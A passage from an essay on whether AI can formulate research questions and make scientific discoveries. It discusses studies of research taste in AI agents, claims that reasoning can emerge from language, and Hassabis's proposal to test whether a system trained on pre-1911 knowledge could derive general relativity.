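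Experts may also be wrong about which proposals are better. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) avoids this problem by using recorded results to decide which of two possible directions was better for an agent at a given point in a long task. A student model trained to make this kind of judgement chose better on tasks it had not seen, and its advice raised another agent's success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%. This supports the fourth premise for tasks that end in a clear success or failure, but many research projects don't end that way.

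Models may find it easier to choose a general research direction than to work out a concrete approach. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had AI agents read the literature in four areas of computing up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 research proposals, then compared these with the papers people published in the same areas in 2026. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions that people went on to pursue, but much worse at turning them into concrete approaches.

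Agents score higher in this comparison when their ideas resemble other people's, so it could penalise a brilliant idea that nobody else had. As a check, experts rated proposals and papers without knowing which came from AI. They gave the lowest ratings to the AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, so the agents had probably not found good ideas that people had missed.

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, offers some contrary evidence. In each of five runs, an agent came up with its own question and produced a finished paper, and AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near the standard of an academic workshop. But Fujimura had set the general area in a sentence or two, and when those sentences changed during development, what the agent chose to study also changed greatly. AI reviewers can also be too generous. One that Kirgis's agents used recommended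 accepting early drafts of papers that the human experts later rejected.

### Can discovery come from language?

*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) argues that scientific reasoning could emerge from systems trained mainly on language. Many researchers assume that good reasoning needs an explicit model of the world, with language added on top. The paper compares this to the belief that a flying machine needs flapping wings. Inventors tried to copy birds for centuries, but the design that worked had fixed wings. Likewise, a large body of text may describe the world well enough for a network to reason by recombining what the text contains.

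Jimenez and colleagues' own example is Denario, a group of cooperating AI agents. Here too, researchers stated the problem. They asked Denario to find the hidden symmetries that keep certain alternative theories of gravity free of a known defect, and it found them by itself. Jimenez and colleagues say their conclusion depends on AI scientists going on to succeed, and discoveries made since they wrote in June have partly met that condition.

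However, success would not show that world models are unnecessary. A model trained on language might learn a world model without anyone building one in, and Richens and Everitt's theorem suggests that an agent would have to learn a causal model to do well under enough changes in its environment. Today's leading models also train by reinforcement learning and use tools such as Lean, so their discoveries do not come from predicting text alone.

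Jimenez and colleagues still think that framing meaningful questions is a human task. They say AI is superb at exploring the "adjacent possible", the biologist Stuart Kauffman's name for what is within reach of existing knowledge, while scientists at their best create new possibilities. But they also say that perhaps the overwhelming majority of research papers stay within the adjacent possible. If they are right, the contrast between scientists and AI depends on a few exceptional scientists, and most scientists would be poor examples of the third premise.

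### Could a machine in 1911 find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis has proposed testing whether AI can match one of those exceptional scientists. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), the idea is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

Much of the material was available by then. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and had begun to connect gravity with acceleration in 1907. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, and that it does so faster than Newton's law predicts, by about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century. In general relativity, the extra rotation in each orbit is

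6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is Newton's constant, M is the sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit and e measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury goes round the sun about 415 times a century, which gives a total of 43 arcseconds.

Passing the test would be strong evidence that ordinary training can produce a new way of representing a problem. The system would have to replace a force between bodies with the curvature of space and time, which in Yang and colleagues' terms means changing R. It would also need new concepts, which Collins thinks only a scientific community can develop.

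But what a pass would show depends on the instructions. If researchers asked for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity and explains Mercury's orbit, they would have given the system the problem and a way to check its answer. A pass would then show exceptional problem-solving, but not that the system could find the problem for itself. To show that, it would have to notice unprompted that Newton's theory conflicts with special relativity and decide that the conflict was worth pursuing.

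The researchers would also have to keep later knowledge out of the system. A modern footnote in an old book could reveal the answer, and researchers could supply it themselves by generating thousands of theories and picking the one they recognised. Explaining Mercury's orbit would not be enough by itself, since some astronomers of the time explained it by dust near the sun. A better check would be a prediction that nobody had yet tested. For example, general relativity predicts that starlight passing close to the sun bends by about 1.75 arcseconds, roughly twice the figure Einstein published in 1911.

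A failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so the system might fail for lack of data even if the training method were good enough. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. If the system missed general relativity but worked out Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom from the same texts, it would still have done something most of those physicists did not.
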